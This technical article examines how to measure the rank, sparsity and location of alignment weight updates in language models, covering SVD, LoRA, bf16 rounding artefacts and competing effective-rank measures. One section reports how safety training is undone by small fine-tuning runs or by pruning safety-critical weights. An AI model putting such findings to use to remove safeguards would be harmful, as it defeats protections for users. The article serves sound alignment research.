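# Measuring the rank and location of alignment weight updates

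## What a weight update is and what people claim about it

Alignment training teaches a language model to follow instructions, give answers people prefer and refuse harmful requests. It does this by changing the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the model turns input text into output text. The weight update is the difference between the weights before and after training. Researchers have used such differences, along with other measurements on the weights, to argue that alignment is a small change, in that it uses few independent directions or is located in few layers or few individual weights. Some of them think this explains why safety training is so easy to undo.

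### Base model, aligned model and the update between them

Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, which are tables of numbers. The network represents text as vectors (lists of numbers), and multiplying a vector by a matrix produces another vector. Almost all current language models are transformers, which stack many layers, each with its own matrices. Some of these matrices belong to the attention component, which moves information between positions in the text, and others to the MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured 168 such matrices in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B and 252 in Qwen3-8B. "The rank of the update" therefore usually refers to an average over a hundred or more matrices.

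Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, divide training into three stages. Pretraining on a large body of text gives the model its capabilities. Instruction tuning teaches it to respond to requests. Safety fine-tuning trains it to favour outputs that people judge safe, for instance by giving it refusals to imitate, or by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of a better and a worse answer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) uses the common shorthand in which the base model has had only pretraining and the aligned model is the same model after further training for instruction following, human preference and safety.

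The weight update, for each matrix, is

ΔW = W(aligned) − W(base).

This subtraction captures every change between the two models, and safety is only part of that. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) therefore study both the ordinary difference between base and aligned model and a second update, which they made by fine-tuning the base model only on the safe answers in a safety dataset. The choice of update can matter a good deal. Using the checkpoints published between training stages of OLMo 2 1B, Altaf found that supervised fine-tuning had produced an update 9.8% of the size of the weights (size being the square root of the sum of squared entries), while the DPO and reinforcement learning updates were each less than 0.5%. The base-to-aligned ΔW for that model therefore comes almost entirely from supervised fine-tuning.

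### Directions and rank

Singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece responds to a single direction of input and produces output along a single direction, multiplied by a strength. These strengths are the singular values, and the convention is to list them from largest to smallest. The input directions all stand at right angles to one another, and so do the output directions. A 2-by-2 update is enough to show it:

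```
| 3  1 |     | 2  2 |     |  1  -1 |
| 1  3 |  =  | 2  2 |  +  | -1   1 |
```

The first piece turns the input (1, 1) into (4, 4) and turns (1, −1) into zero, so its strength is 4. The second turns (1, −1) into (2, −2) and (1, 1) into zero, so its strength is 2. Each output direction matches its input direction in this example, but in general they differ. The squares of the singular values, 16 and 4, add up to 20, and so do the squares of the four entries, 9 + 1 + 1 + 9. This total is called the energy of the matrix, and the first piece accounts for 80% of it.

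The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. The matrix above has rank two, and each of its pieces has rank one. Keeping the k strongest pieces gives the closest possible matrix of rank k, with a squared error equal to the energy of the pieces left out. This is an old theorem, which Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026) give as background in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation*. Dropping the second piece here gives a squared error of 4, out of a total energy of 20. The theorem is about the entries of the matrix and doesn't guarantee how a model with the truncated matrix will behave.

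Altaf points out that updates from unrestricted training are full rank in the strict sense, because none of their singular values is exactly zero. People who call such an update low-rank are using a looser measure that discounts directions with small singular values, and the rule for discounting them is open to dispute.

### LoRA

A weight update is certain to have low rank when the training method imposes it. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced such a method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the pretrained matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W₀ + BA. If B has r columns and A has r rows, the update BA has rank at most r, which the user picks in advance. This leaves far fewer entries to train. A 12,288-by-12,288 matrix, the size of those in GPT-3's attention layers, has about 151 million entries, whereas B and A have 98,304 between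 them when r is 4.

Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change a model needs for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank", and their results on GPT-3 fit this. With LoRA on two of the attention matrices in each layer, rank 1 scored 73.4% on a test of translating questions into database queries, and rank 64 scored 73.5%. They did not expect a small rank to be enough for every task. In a footnote, they give the example of a task in a different language from the pretraining text, where retraining the whole model could well do better.

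LoRA's success means that a low-rank update can often achieve the goal, but it does not show whether training produces a low-rank update when the rank is unconstrained. In at least one safety case, it apparently does not. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning all of a model's weights on refusals produced updates with a high stable rank (total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction) in most layers, and proposes LoRA to keep the rank low.

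### Low rank is different from sparsity

A matrix is sparse if most of its entries are zero. People often treat a sparse update and a low-rank update as the same kind of small change, but either can occur without the other:

```
1 0 0 0        1 1 1 1
0 1 0 0        1 1 1 1
0 0 1 0        1 1 1 1
0 0 0 1        1 1 1 1
```

The diagonal matrix on the left has full rank, since all four singular values equal 1, even though only four of its sixteen entries are nonzero. The all-ones matrix has no zero entries and has rank one. The contrast grows with size. At 4,096 by 4,096, a typical width for a mid-sized model, adding the diagonal matrix would change one weight in 4,096 and use every available direction, while adding the all-ones matrix would change every weight and use a single direction.

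Real training produces updates like the diagonal one. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they include preference methods such as DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. Yet in the four models whose rank they report, the update matrices averaged more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. The changed weights were spread across the model, with a similar share in nearly every matrix of every layer except the normalisation layers, which hardly moved. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged. The figures depend somewhat on numerical precision, because Mukherjee and colleagues count a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Even so, the reinforcement learning updates are small when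 measured by the number of weights changed, but not when measured by rank.

### Four claims

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from running together four claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | What it means | What one has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The update has low rank | A few directions hold nearly all the energy of ΔW | The singular values of ΔW, next to those of comparable matrices |
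| The update is localised | ΔW is close to zero outside a few weights or layers | The size of the change, weight by weight or layer by layer |
| The update is compressible | Far fewer numbers can stand in for ΔW with the behaviour preserved | The behaviour of a model rebuilt from the compressed update |
| The behaviour is causally concentrated | Safe behaviour depends on one small identifiable part and not on the rest | The behaviour with that part removed, and with other parts removed |

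Adding a rank-one matrix to every layer would give a low-rank update that is not localised, while retraining all the weights in a single layer would give a localised update that is not low-rank. Compressibility does not imply low rank, since a sparse, full-rank update can be stored compactly as a list of positions and values. It does not imply causal concentration either, since the directions that compression discards might also have been able to produce the behaviour.

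Claims about low rank can also be confused because they concern different objects. Balzano and colleagues distinguish low rank in weights, in adapters such as LoRA's, in gradients and in activations (the vectors that pass through the network as it runs), and a finding about one does not automatically apply to another. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, concludes that alignment by human preference is "localized, directional, and low-rank". The experiments copied activations from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B into its base model, one layer at a time, on 80 preference pairs. Most of the effect appeared around layer 8 of 16, and four components of the activations at a neighbouring layer reproduced nearly all of it. These experiments did not measure ΔW. The activations at layer 8 include the effects of weight changes in all earlier layers, so an update spread evenly over the early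 layers could produce the same peak.

The best-known figures on localisation have a similar limit. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for parts of Llama2-chat models that matter for refusals but not for ordinary tasks. They chose these parts using importance scores, which estimate how much a behaviour depends on each weight. They reported that removing about 3% of the weights, or about 2.5% of the ranks, broke the model's safety while mostly preserving its other abilities. These are percentages of the aligned model's own weight matrices. They did not subtract a base model, so the 2.5% is not the rank of an update.

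These claims are easily merged in summaries of earlier work. In one sentence of its review, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) moves from the claim that a small number of "neurons, layers, and directions" control safety to the claim that safety occupies a low-dimensional subspace. The paper's own low-rank result is about a different object, the Fisher matrix, which describes how sensitive the probability of a given answer is to small changes in the weights. In its base model, the strongest direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. This is evidence about which weight changes would matter, but it doesn't show which changes alignment made.

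### From a small footprint to fragile safety

The rank and location of alignment updates matter in practice because safety training is not durable. Guo and colleagues took aligned models that complied with almost no harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose to as much as 85.7%. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) notes that as few as 10 examples are enough when the training data is deliberately harmful.

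A small change to the weights seems like a natural explanation for why safe behaviour is fragile. Roughly, the argument is that alignment changes the weights little, safe behaviour depends on that small change, later fine-tuning disturbs it, and the disturbance removes the safe behaviour. Each step needs its own evidence. Wei and colleagues write that the sparsity of the safety-critical weights "may help explain" the fragility. *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes a more specific claim about ΔW itself: fine-tuning damages safety by counteracting the strongest directions of the alignment update.

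Whether alignment changes little depends on the measure, as the sparse full-rank updates already show. Perin and colleagues provide evidence that safe behaviour depends on a small part of the update. In a Llama-2-7B model that they had aligned with DPO, keeping only the six strongest directions of each update matrix brought the success rate of harmful requests to within one percentage point of the fully aligned model's. Six directions were therefore enough in that model, though the test does not show whether they were necessary. Attempts to find a fixed safety region in the weights have been less successful. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) finds no agreement on whether such a region consists of weights, neurons, layers or LoRA parameters, and only low to moderate overlap between the regions that one method finds from different datasets.

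The weakest step in the argument is probably the assumption that later fine-tuning will hit the small part. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that a random change to n weights puts, on average, a fraction d/n of its squared length into any fixed set of d directions. For a model with 7 billion weights and a million safety-relevant directions, that is one part in 7,000. On this reasoning, if safety depends on few directions, it should be robust to unrelated training, which would nearly always miss them. The argument therefore needs a mechanism that steers fine-tuning towards those directions. Springer and colleagues propose that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path of training into them even when its first steps avoid them. They prove that, under their assumptions, the damage early in training grows at least as fast as the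 fourth power of training time.

Direct measurements give mixed results. Perin and colleagues found that the top directions of the alignment update always held a smaller share of the total change after further fine-tuning, and that models in which this share fell more tended to lose more safety. But fine-tuning that missed those directions entirely would normally lower the share too, because it adds change elsewhere. Ponkshe and colleagues found that later updates fell no more along the top alignment directions than along random ones, whether the training data were mathematics problems or harmful answers. Changes along the top directions did have more effect on both useful and harmful behaviour.

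The final step in the argument is that safe behaviour is lost because the small part is damaged. Wei and colleagues, whose figures people most often cite for the argument, found evidence against this step. They froze the weights that scored highest for safety and then fine-tuned the rest on harmless data. With 67% of all weights frozen, fine-tuning on 100 examples still raised the success rate of harmful requests to 89%, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen. They suggest that fine-tuning can build new pathways around the old mechanism. Other explanations don't require a small region. *Beyond Safe Data* describes a theory that aligned models revert towards their pretraining distribution because there is so much less alignment data than pretraining data.

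The word "shallow" suggests more than even a sound argument would establish. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes the shallow alignment hypothesis as the idea that some post-training changes refusals and response style more readily than it changes broader knowledge and reasoning. It argues that finding localised components for refusal supports the view that some refusal behaviour is modular, but does not show that safety as a whole is an added filter. Other authors use "shallow" to mean that alignment mainly affects the first few words of an answer. This describes the model's outputs and is compatible with a weight update of any rank.

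### The order of work

Measuring an update takes five stages, and an error in any of them spoils the later ones. The first is to obtain the update and check that the aligned model really descends from the supposed base and that low numerical precision has not erased part of the difference or created a false one. The second is to summarise the singular values, or the sizes of the changes, in numbers that someone else can reproduce. The third is to compare those numbers with baselines, which are the values the same measure takes on a random matrix of the same shape and on models trained in the same way on data without alignment content. These three stages describe only the weights. Learning about behaviour requires a fourth, which is to remove, replace or revert parts of the update and test both safety and performance on ordinary tasks. The last is to interpret the results, which largely means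 deciding which of the four claims they bear on, and for which models.

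## Getting a weight difference that can be trusted

Subtracting one checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) from another always gives a matrix with singular values, whether or not the difference has anything to do with alignment. Before measuring the difference, researchers therefore need to check how the two checkpoints are related, what they were trained on, and the numerical precision of their weights.

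### Finding the real parent

OLMo 2 1B is attractive for this kind of study because its intermediate checkpoints are published, but subtracting the main base release from the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoint does not isolate the changes made by SFT. Altaf compared the two and found a cosine of 0.00 over all 112 matrices. The cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the size of each set of weights. It is 1 for identical weights and about 0 for unrelated ones. The two models do not even share their random starting values. The SFT checkpoint does match the end of a mid-training run (a late phase of pretraining), with a cosine of 0.995, but the developers published that run only as a side branch. The model card does not explain the mismatch with the main release, and Altaf had not confirmed its cause with the maintainers.

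The wrong difference has a stable rank 0.077 times the maximum, close to the real update's 0.080 and far from a random matrix's 0.336. Rank measures cannot catch the error, partly because they ignore the overall scale of a matrix, which would have revealed it. If two sets of weights have equal size and cosine c, their difference is √(2(1 − c)) times that size. This is 141% for unrelated models. At a cosine of 0.995 it is 10%, in line with the 9.8% that Altaf measured for the real update. The size of ΔW relative to W is therefore worth reporting as well as the cosine.

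Neither number alone is enough to identify a model's base. All seven base-and-instruct pairs that Altaf checked had cosines of at least 0.99, but three Qwen models specialised in code or mathematics had cosines of only 0.20 to 0.60 with their true bases, because extensive further training had changed their weights so much. A wrong base can also have a high cosine. Two other mid-training runs of OLMo 2 1B reach 0.991 with the SFT checkpoint. By the formula above, subtracting one of those would give a difference with a norm about 13% of that of the weights instead of 10%, and nearly twice the energy, and the excess would not come from fine-tuning. Where several candidates exist, one should compare them all and check the best match against the developers' account of the training.

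### Separating safety from the rest of post-training

Even with the right parent, safety is only part of the difference between a base model and its instruct version, which also reflects chat format, tone, instruction following and often a good deal of mathematics and code. Comparing the checkpoint from each training stage with the one before it helps separate these changes. If later checkpoints are compared with the base model instead, SFT can swamp the later stages, as it does in OLMo 2 1B. In Altaf's own runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the SFT update had a size of 10.4 and the DPO update that followed had a size of 1.37, so preference training would account for roughly 2% of the energy of a difference taken from the base model.

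A training stage can also cover more than safety, since preference data can reward helpfulness and style too. Getting a safety-only difference requires a separate training run, such as the one in which Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on safe answers alone. In such a run, the researcher knows the parent model and the data, chooses the numerical precision, and can repeat the same setup on data without safety content as a matched control. But the run measures what safety data do to a base model on their own, whereas a released model learned to refuse while learning many other things, and the changes from learning each thing separately may not add up to the change from learning them together.

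### Changes too small to store

Developers usually release weights in bf16, a format that spends 16 bits on each number: one for the sign, eight for the power of two and seven for the digits. Seven bits allow only 128 values between one power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. Near 0.01, the available values are

```
0.009949     0.010010     0.010071
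```

Suppose a weight is 0.010010 and a training step adds 0.000003, a typical amount in reinforcement learning. The result, 0.010013, rounds back to 0.010010. To change the weight, the step would have to add about 0.00003, half the gap to the next representable value. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) calls this effect update absorption. Its rule of thumb is that a change disappears if it is smaller than about 1/256 of the weight.

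Whether the absorbed change is lost depends on how the training software stores its weights. If the only copy is in bf16, every step starts again from the same rounded value, so a thousand small steps can leave the weight unchanged. More commonly, the software keeps a master copy in fp32, a 32-bit format with much finer gaps, and rounds it to bf16 for each computation. Small changes then accumulate in the master copy, and after about ten steps in the same direction the bf16 value changes too.

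Altaf's first training runs kept the weights in bf16. Between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed, and the "update" was an artefact of rounding. With fp32 weights, at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same. Counting unchanged weights takes one line of code, and anyone training their own models should do it before computing singular values.

Outsiders cannot check a released model against the developer's master copy, so they have to estimate how much of the stored difference could be rounding. Altaf does this by adding a random error of up to half a gap to every weight, independently for the two checkpoints. The largest singular value of the resulting error matrix is the rounding floor. Rounding alone cannot produce a larger singular value, so the share of the update's singular values above the floor is the share that rounding cannot explain.

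| Released update | Size relative to the weights | Entries exactly zero | Directions above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base to instruct | 8.4% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 1.2% | 14.0% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT to DPO | 0.4% | 38.8% | 13% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO to reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 51.6% | 3% |

Rounding is a minor concern for most of the thirteen pairs Altaf measured, but it is serious for the pairs in the last two rows, which cover the stages people most associate with alignment. Their threshold counts, which include every singular value above 1% of the largest, still came to 91% and 92% of the maximum. Most of the directions in those counts may be rounding error.

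The floor overestimates the rounding error because it treats the two errors at each weight as independent. When a weight has barely moved, both checkpoints round it to the same value and the errors cancel exactly, which is why Altaf also reports the share of zero entries. That share can mislead when the checkpoints use different formats, because subtracting an fp32 number from a bf16 one leaves a small remainder almost everywhere, even where training changed nothing. Altaf found 0.0% zero entries in the SFT update of OLMo 2 1B, whose mid-training parent is in fp32, so that figure is little evidence of which weights training changed.

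Rounding can also cause errors later in an experiment, when a researcher edits an update and writes it back into a bf16 model. In one of Altaf's tests, which shrank a whole update very slightly, storage in bf16 erased 88% of the intended change. If such an edit appears to have no effect, the reason could be that rounding erased it.

### The dispute over sparse reinforcement learning updates

Rounding is also central to a disagreement about whether reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a model. Mukherjee and colleagues reported sparse but nearly full-rank updates using a tolerance of 0.00001, and in some models the sparsity depends heavily on that choice. With a tolerance a thousand times smaller, the share of weights counted as unchanged falls from 96% to 72% in a model trained with KTO, a preference method, and from 81% to 52% in a mathematics model, but it hardly changes in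 DeepSeekMath 7B.

Besides counting the weights that changed during a run, Mukherjee and colleagues went back to the starting model and trained only those weights on the same data. They did this for DPO and for PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps. The retrained models did slightly better on the test tasks than the models from the first runs, averaging 41.9% against 40.3% for DPO and 72.2% against 69.8% for PRIME. They also ended up with nearly the same weights, with 94.0% matching for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, and all of them matching at a looser tolerance of 0.0001.

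Those matches are less striking given that most weights hardly change during training. Released models trained with the same two algorithms match their own starting points on 81% and 77% of weights. The perfect match at a tolerance of 0.0001 is even weaker evidence, because that tolerance is 200 times the learning rate (the setting that scales each training step) and few weights probably changed that much.

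The last piece of evidence was overlap between runs. When two runs differed only in random seed, 60.5% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. Overlap stayed above chance when the data and the algorithm changed too. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning works through a small and partly reusable subnetwork. They classified 72% of the weights in one PRIME run as never updated. Their main explanation was that the training text is close to what the model would already write, so training has little to correct. In support, they found that DPO without prior fine-tuning on similar data left only about 7% of weights unchanged.

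### The recount

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, objected to the fixed tolerance. It would count weights of 0.000001 and 0.000002 as equal, although they are about 134 bf16 values apart. The tolerance hides changes only in weights below roughly 0.002, but a model can have many weights that small. Above that size, neighbouring bf16 values are more than 0.00001 apart. Zhu and colleagues instead counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than a thousandth of its own size. Two different bf16 values always differ by more than that, so the test in effect checks whether the stored bits are identical.

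By this count, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged across twelve models trained with reinforcement learning, and 0.6% to 19% across three trained with SFT. The reinforcement learning models were mostly newer reasoning models, and the two with the fewest unchanged weights were trained for unusually long, so the lower range is not purely a correction of the earlier one. Mukherjee and colleagues' strictest tolerance comes closer to a recount of their own models and gives 50% to 88%. Both ranges are still above the SFT range.

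Zhu and colleagues disagree more sharply about what the contrast means. When they raised the learning rate so that more changes would be large enough to register, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite separate work by Idan Shenfeld and others in which it mostly disappeared under 32-bit storage. Zhu and colleagues see the sparsity as a by-product of rounding combined with a real preference for certain locations, which the pretrained model determines. Five runs that started from one model but used different data and algorithms changed overlapping sets of weights. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The shared changes formed visible stripes along rows and columns.

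To test whether the pretrained weights cause this pattern, Zhu and colleagues rotated or reordered parts of two layers without changing the model's outputs. Overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere, which ties the pattern to the starting weights. The test may not rule out rounding as the reason, because a rotation also changes which entries are small, and small updates survive rounding most easily in small entries. Zhu and colleagues also found that changes landed on small weights more often than chance would predict. Some of the overlap between seeds may therefore arise because every run starts with the same small weights, although no one has measured how much.

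### How a dense change comes to look sparse

Miahi and Belilovsky worked out why absorption is so common in reinforcement learning. Nearly all such training uses a version of Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. (The gradient gives the direction and strength with which the training objective pulls on the weight.) A gradient that is steadily large makes both averages large, so the step usually comes out close to the learning rate whatever the gradient's size. With a learning rate of 0.000003 and a threshold of 1/256 of the weight, a single step tends to vanish for any weight larger than

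256 × 0.000003 ≈ 0.00077.

In the five models they examined, 95% to 98% of weights were above that size. Direct measurement showed that about 99% of weights kept the same bf16 value from one step to the next, while about 99% of gradients were nonzero. These results are evidence against the idea that most weights receive no training signal. They also suggest that part of the contrast with SFT comes from learning rates, which are usually higher in SFT. In their reinforcement learning runs, training became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005.

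The clearest test compares the same steps in two formats. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *SparseRL-Sync* while training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with five variants of reinforcement learning. At each update, more than 99.4% of the fp32 weights changed, but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the bf16 weights did. For one variant, they also tried FP16, which has finer gaps than bf16, and the coarser FP8. In FP16, 2.4% of the weights changed, and in FP8, 0.07% did. *AuroraRL* (2026) similarly reports that in Qwen3-8B, only 1.27% of the weights that changed in fp32 during a step also changed in bf16.

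These figures all describe one step or a few steps. Mukherjee and Zhu compared models before and after whole training runs, over which small changes can accumulate in a master copy. Absorption explains why a dense update can look sparse, but it isn't enough to predict whether a particular model will end up with 70% or 30% of its weights unchanged, which also depends on how long training lasts and how often successive steps cancel out.

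The choice of optimiser also affects how many weights change. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) compared AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, with plain stochastic gradient descent, whose steps, unlike AdamW's, grow and shrink with the gradient. On Qwen3-8B, AdamW changed about 10% of the weights, while gradient descent changed about 0.01% and performed competitively. The gradient descent updates also had a much lower effective rank, partly because 0.01% of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix is about 1,700 entries, and a matrix with 1,700 nonzero entries cannot have a rank above 1,700. The number of changed weights differed a thousandfold for similar performance, so it is difficult to treat that number as a property of what the model learned.

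### What survives

Reinforcement learning and preference training typically leave far more stored weights unchanged than SFT does. For a model run in bf16, this is a property of the model and not only of the measurement, because a weight with the same stored value cannot contribute to any change in behaviour. However, it does not show that training ignored those weights. Most of the weights that look untouched did receive gradients, and in fp32 most of them moved.

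It is still unclear whether it matters which weights are trained. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) trained randomly chosen subsets, each containing 1% of the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, and several matched or beat full reinforcement learning. If random subsets work this well, successfully retraining the subnetwork that Mukherjee and colleagues found does not show that the model needed that particular subnetwork. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) found evidence that the choice does matter in on-policy distillation, where a model learns from a teacher's judgements of the model's own outputs. Retraining only the weights that had changed reached 35.10% accuracy, close to the 35.52% of full training, while a random set of the same size reached 32.92%. The results may differ because *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* gave the random subsets their own learning rates, whereas the distillation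 runs kept the settings of full training. If so, the choice of weights might matter mainly when the training settings are not adjusted to suit them.

The reported ranks are a separate problem. Rounding can turn a dense, low-rank change into a sparse, full-rank one. Suppose that training moves all sixteen weights of a small matrix by the same amount, and that only the weights on the diagonal are small enough for the change to register:

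```
change in fp32        change in bf16
1 1 1 1               1 0 0 0
1 1 1 1               0 1 0 0
1 1 1 1               0 0 1 0
1 1 1 1               0 0 0 1
```

These two matrices earlier showed the difference between sparsity and low rank, and here rounding alone turns the rank-one matrix into the full-rank one. Real cases will be messier, but Mukherjee and colleagues observed the same combination of sparsity and full rank. Rounding may have inflated their figures, though this is only an inference. The OLMo 2 stages make it plausible, since nearly all their directions counted towards the rank but few rose above the rounding floor. However, Altaf's own DPO run, with weights in fp32, still had a threshold count of 97% of the maximum, so a lenient count would probably have been high even without rounding. Saving one preference-training run in both formats and computing the rank of each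 weight difference would show how much rounding adds.

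## Summarising the spectrum in one number

Even a trustworthy weight update has too many singular values to read directly. The 168 matrices that Altaf measured in Qwen2.5-0.5B have about 114,000 in total, and papers on whether an update is low-rank usually reduce such a list to a single number. Five measures are common. They agree on simple matrices but can differ by a factor of fifty on a matrix with one strong direction and many weak ones.

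### Five measures

An update with m rows and n columns has r singular values, where r is the smaller of m and n and also the highest rank the matrix can have. In order of size, they are σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ. The energy share of direction i is its squared singular value divided by the total:

pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²)

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of σᵢ that are at least t × σ₁, often with t = 0.01 | How many directions are not negligible next to the strongest? |
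| Energy rank | smallest k for which p₁ + … + pₖ ≥ 0.9 | How many directions must one keep to retain 90% of the energy? |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), with qᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | How many equally strong directions would be as evenly spread? |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σpᵢ² | How many equally strong directions would have their energy as concentrated? |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁², which equals 1 / p₁ | How many times the energy of the strongest direction is there in total? |

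If a matrix has k equal singular values and the rest are zero, four of these measures give exactly k, and the energy rank gives 90% of k, rounded up. This is why people call all of them ranks. They differ in how they discount weak directions when the singular values are unequal.

The energy rank has the most direct practical meaning. The 90% energy rank, for example, is the smallest rank at which an approximation of the matrix can have a squared error of at most 10% of the energy. The entropy effective rank is based on drawing a direction at random, with probability proportional to its singular value. The entropy measures how hard the draw is to predict, and its exponential is the number of equally likely directions that would be just as hard to predict. If two directions are instead drawn independently, each with probability pᵢ equal to its share of the energy, the chance that they are the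 same is Σpᵢ², and the participation ratio is one divided by that chance. The stable rank depends only on the total energy and the strongest direction.

### One matrix, five answers

Different one-number summaries of the same update can give very different answers. A 100-by-100 update with one singular value equal to 10 and 99 equal to 1 has rank 100, but its strongest direction holds 50.3% of its energy. The energy is the sum of the squared singular values, 100 + 99 = 199, and the strongest direction contributes 100 of it.

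| Measure | Working | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count at 1% | the cutoff is 0.1, and every singular value exceeds it | 100 |
| Entropy effective rank | the singular values sum to 109, and the entropy is 4.48 | 88 |
| 90% energy rank | the target is 179.1, so the strongest direction needs 80 others | 81 |
| Participation ratio | 199² / (100² + 99) | 3.9 |
| Stable rank | 199 / 100 | 2.0 |

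Half of this matrix's energy is in one direction, and the other half is spread evenly over 99 others. One author could call the matrix full-rank and another could call it nearly rank two without either making an arithmetic error.

"Nearly rank two" is the easier description to misuse, because a stable rank of 2 does not mean that two directions are enough to rebuild the matrix. Keeping only two directions here would discard 98 of the 199 units of energy, or 49%. A matrix whose only nonzero singular values are 10 and 9.95 has the same stable rank, but keeping two directions loses nothing. The stable rank is the same in both cases because it does not depend on how the energy outside the strongest direction is distributed.

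### The Rényi family

Altaf explains much of the disagreement by placing three of the measures in a single family. The Rényi entropies are a series of generalisations of Shannon's entropy, each with a number α called its order. Taking the exponential turns each one into an effective rank:

R_α = (p₁^α + p₂^α + … + pᵣ^α)^(1/(1−α))

At order 0, every nonzero share becomes 1, so the sum counts the nonzero directions. The threshold count is similar, but only includes directions above a cutoff. Order 2 gives the participation ratio. As the order α goes to infinity, the largest term dominates the sum, so the sum is approximately p₁^α. The outer exponent is approximately −1/α, so the result approaches 1/p₁, the stable rank.

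Raising the shares to a higher power increases the ratios between them. In the example, the strongest direction has 100 times the energy share of any other. Squaring the shares raises this ratio to 10,000 to 1, so the other 99 directions together barely affect the sum.

| Order α | Effective rank of the example | Strongest direction's part of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% |
| 1/2 | 59.7 | 9% |
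| 1 | 19.7 | 50% |
| 2 (participation ratio) | 3.9 | 99% |
| ∞ (stable rank) | 2.0 | 100% |

The formula is undefined at order 1, but as the order approaches 1, the result approaches the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the energy shares. The entropy effective rank uses the same calculation, but with each singular value's share of the sum of singular values, without squaring. In the example, this lowers the strongest direction's weight from 50% to 9% and raises the result from 20 to 88. Papers do not always describe the difference clearly. *Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), a study of low-rank pretraining methods, describes the entropy effective rank as capturing how broadly a matrix's energy is distributed, but its formula uses the unsquared values. Someone who reimplemented the measure from that description could get a much lower number from the same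 matrix.

For any matrix, R_α falls or stays level as the order rises, so a stable rank lower than the participation ratio is not a distinctive property of an update. A value becomes informative when compared with the same measure on another matrix, such as a random matrix of the same shape.

### High rank by counting

Real updates have smoother spectra than the example, but the measures still disagree widely. For the supervised fine-tuning update of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Altaf reports a threshold count of 97% of the maximum, an entropy effective rank of 82%, a 90% energy rank of 54%, a participation ratio of 38% and a stable rank of 10%.

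The best-known claims that fine-tuning is high-rank use measures from the counting end of this range. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024) reported, as Altaf recounts, that full fine-tuning updates needed 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter to hold 90% of their energy. The near-full ranks that Mukherjee and colleagues found after reinforcement learning are also counts. Biderman's result is good evidence that a LoRA adapter of ordinary size could not closely reproduce those updates, but it does not show that their energy was evenly spread. The example matrix also needs 81 of its 100 directions to hold 90% of its energy, even though one direction holds half.

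*Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper, reports enough figures to work out both descriptions. Zheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train copies of a 32-billion-parameter model on competitive programming problems, with either a strict reward for passing every test or a loose reward for passing only the tests with small inputs, which slow programs can also pass. They subtracted the loose-reward model's weights from the strict-reward model's. The ten strongest directions of the difference held only 10% to 19% of the energy, which they call variance. The strongest fifth of the directions held no more than 80% in any type of matrix, although the attention matrices were more concentrated than the MLP matrices. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the difference is high-rank.

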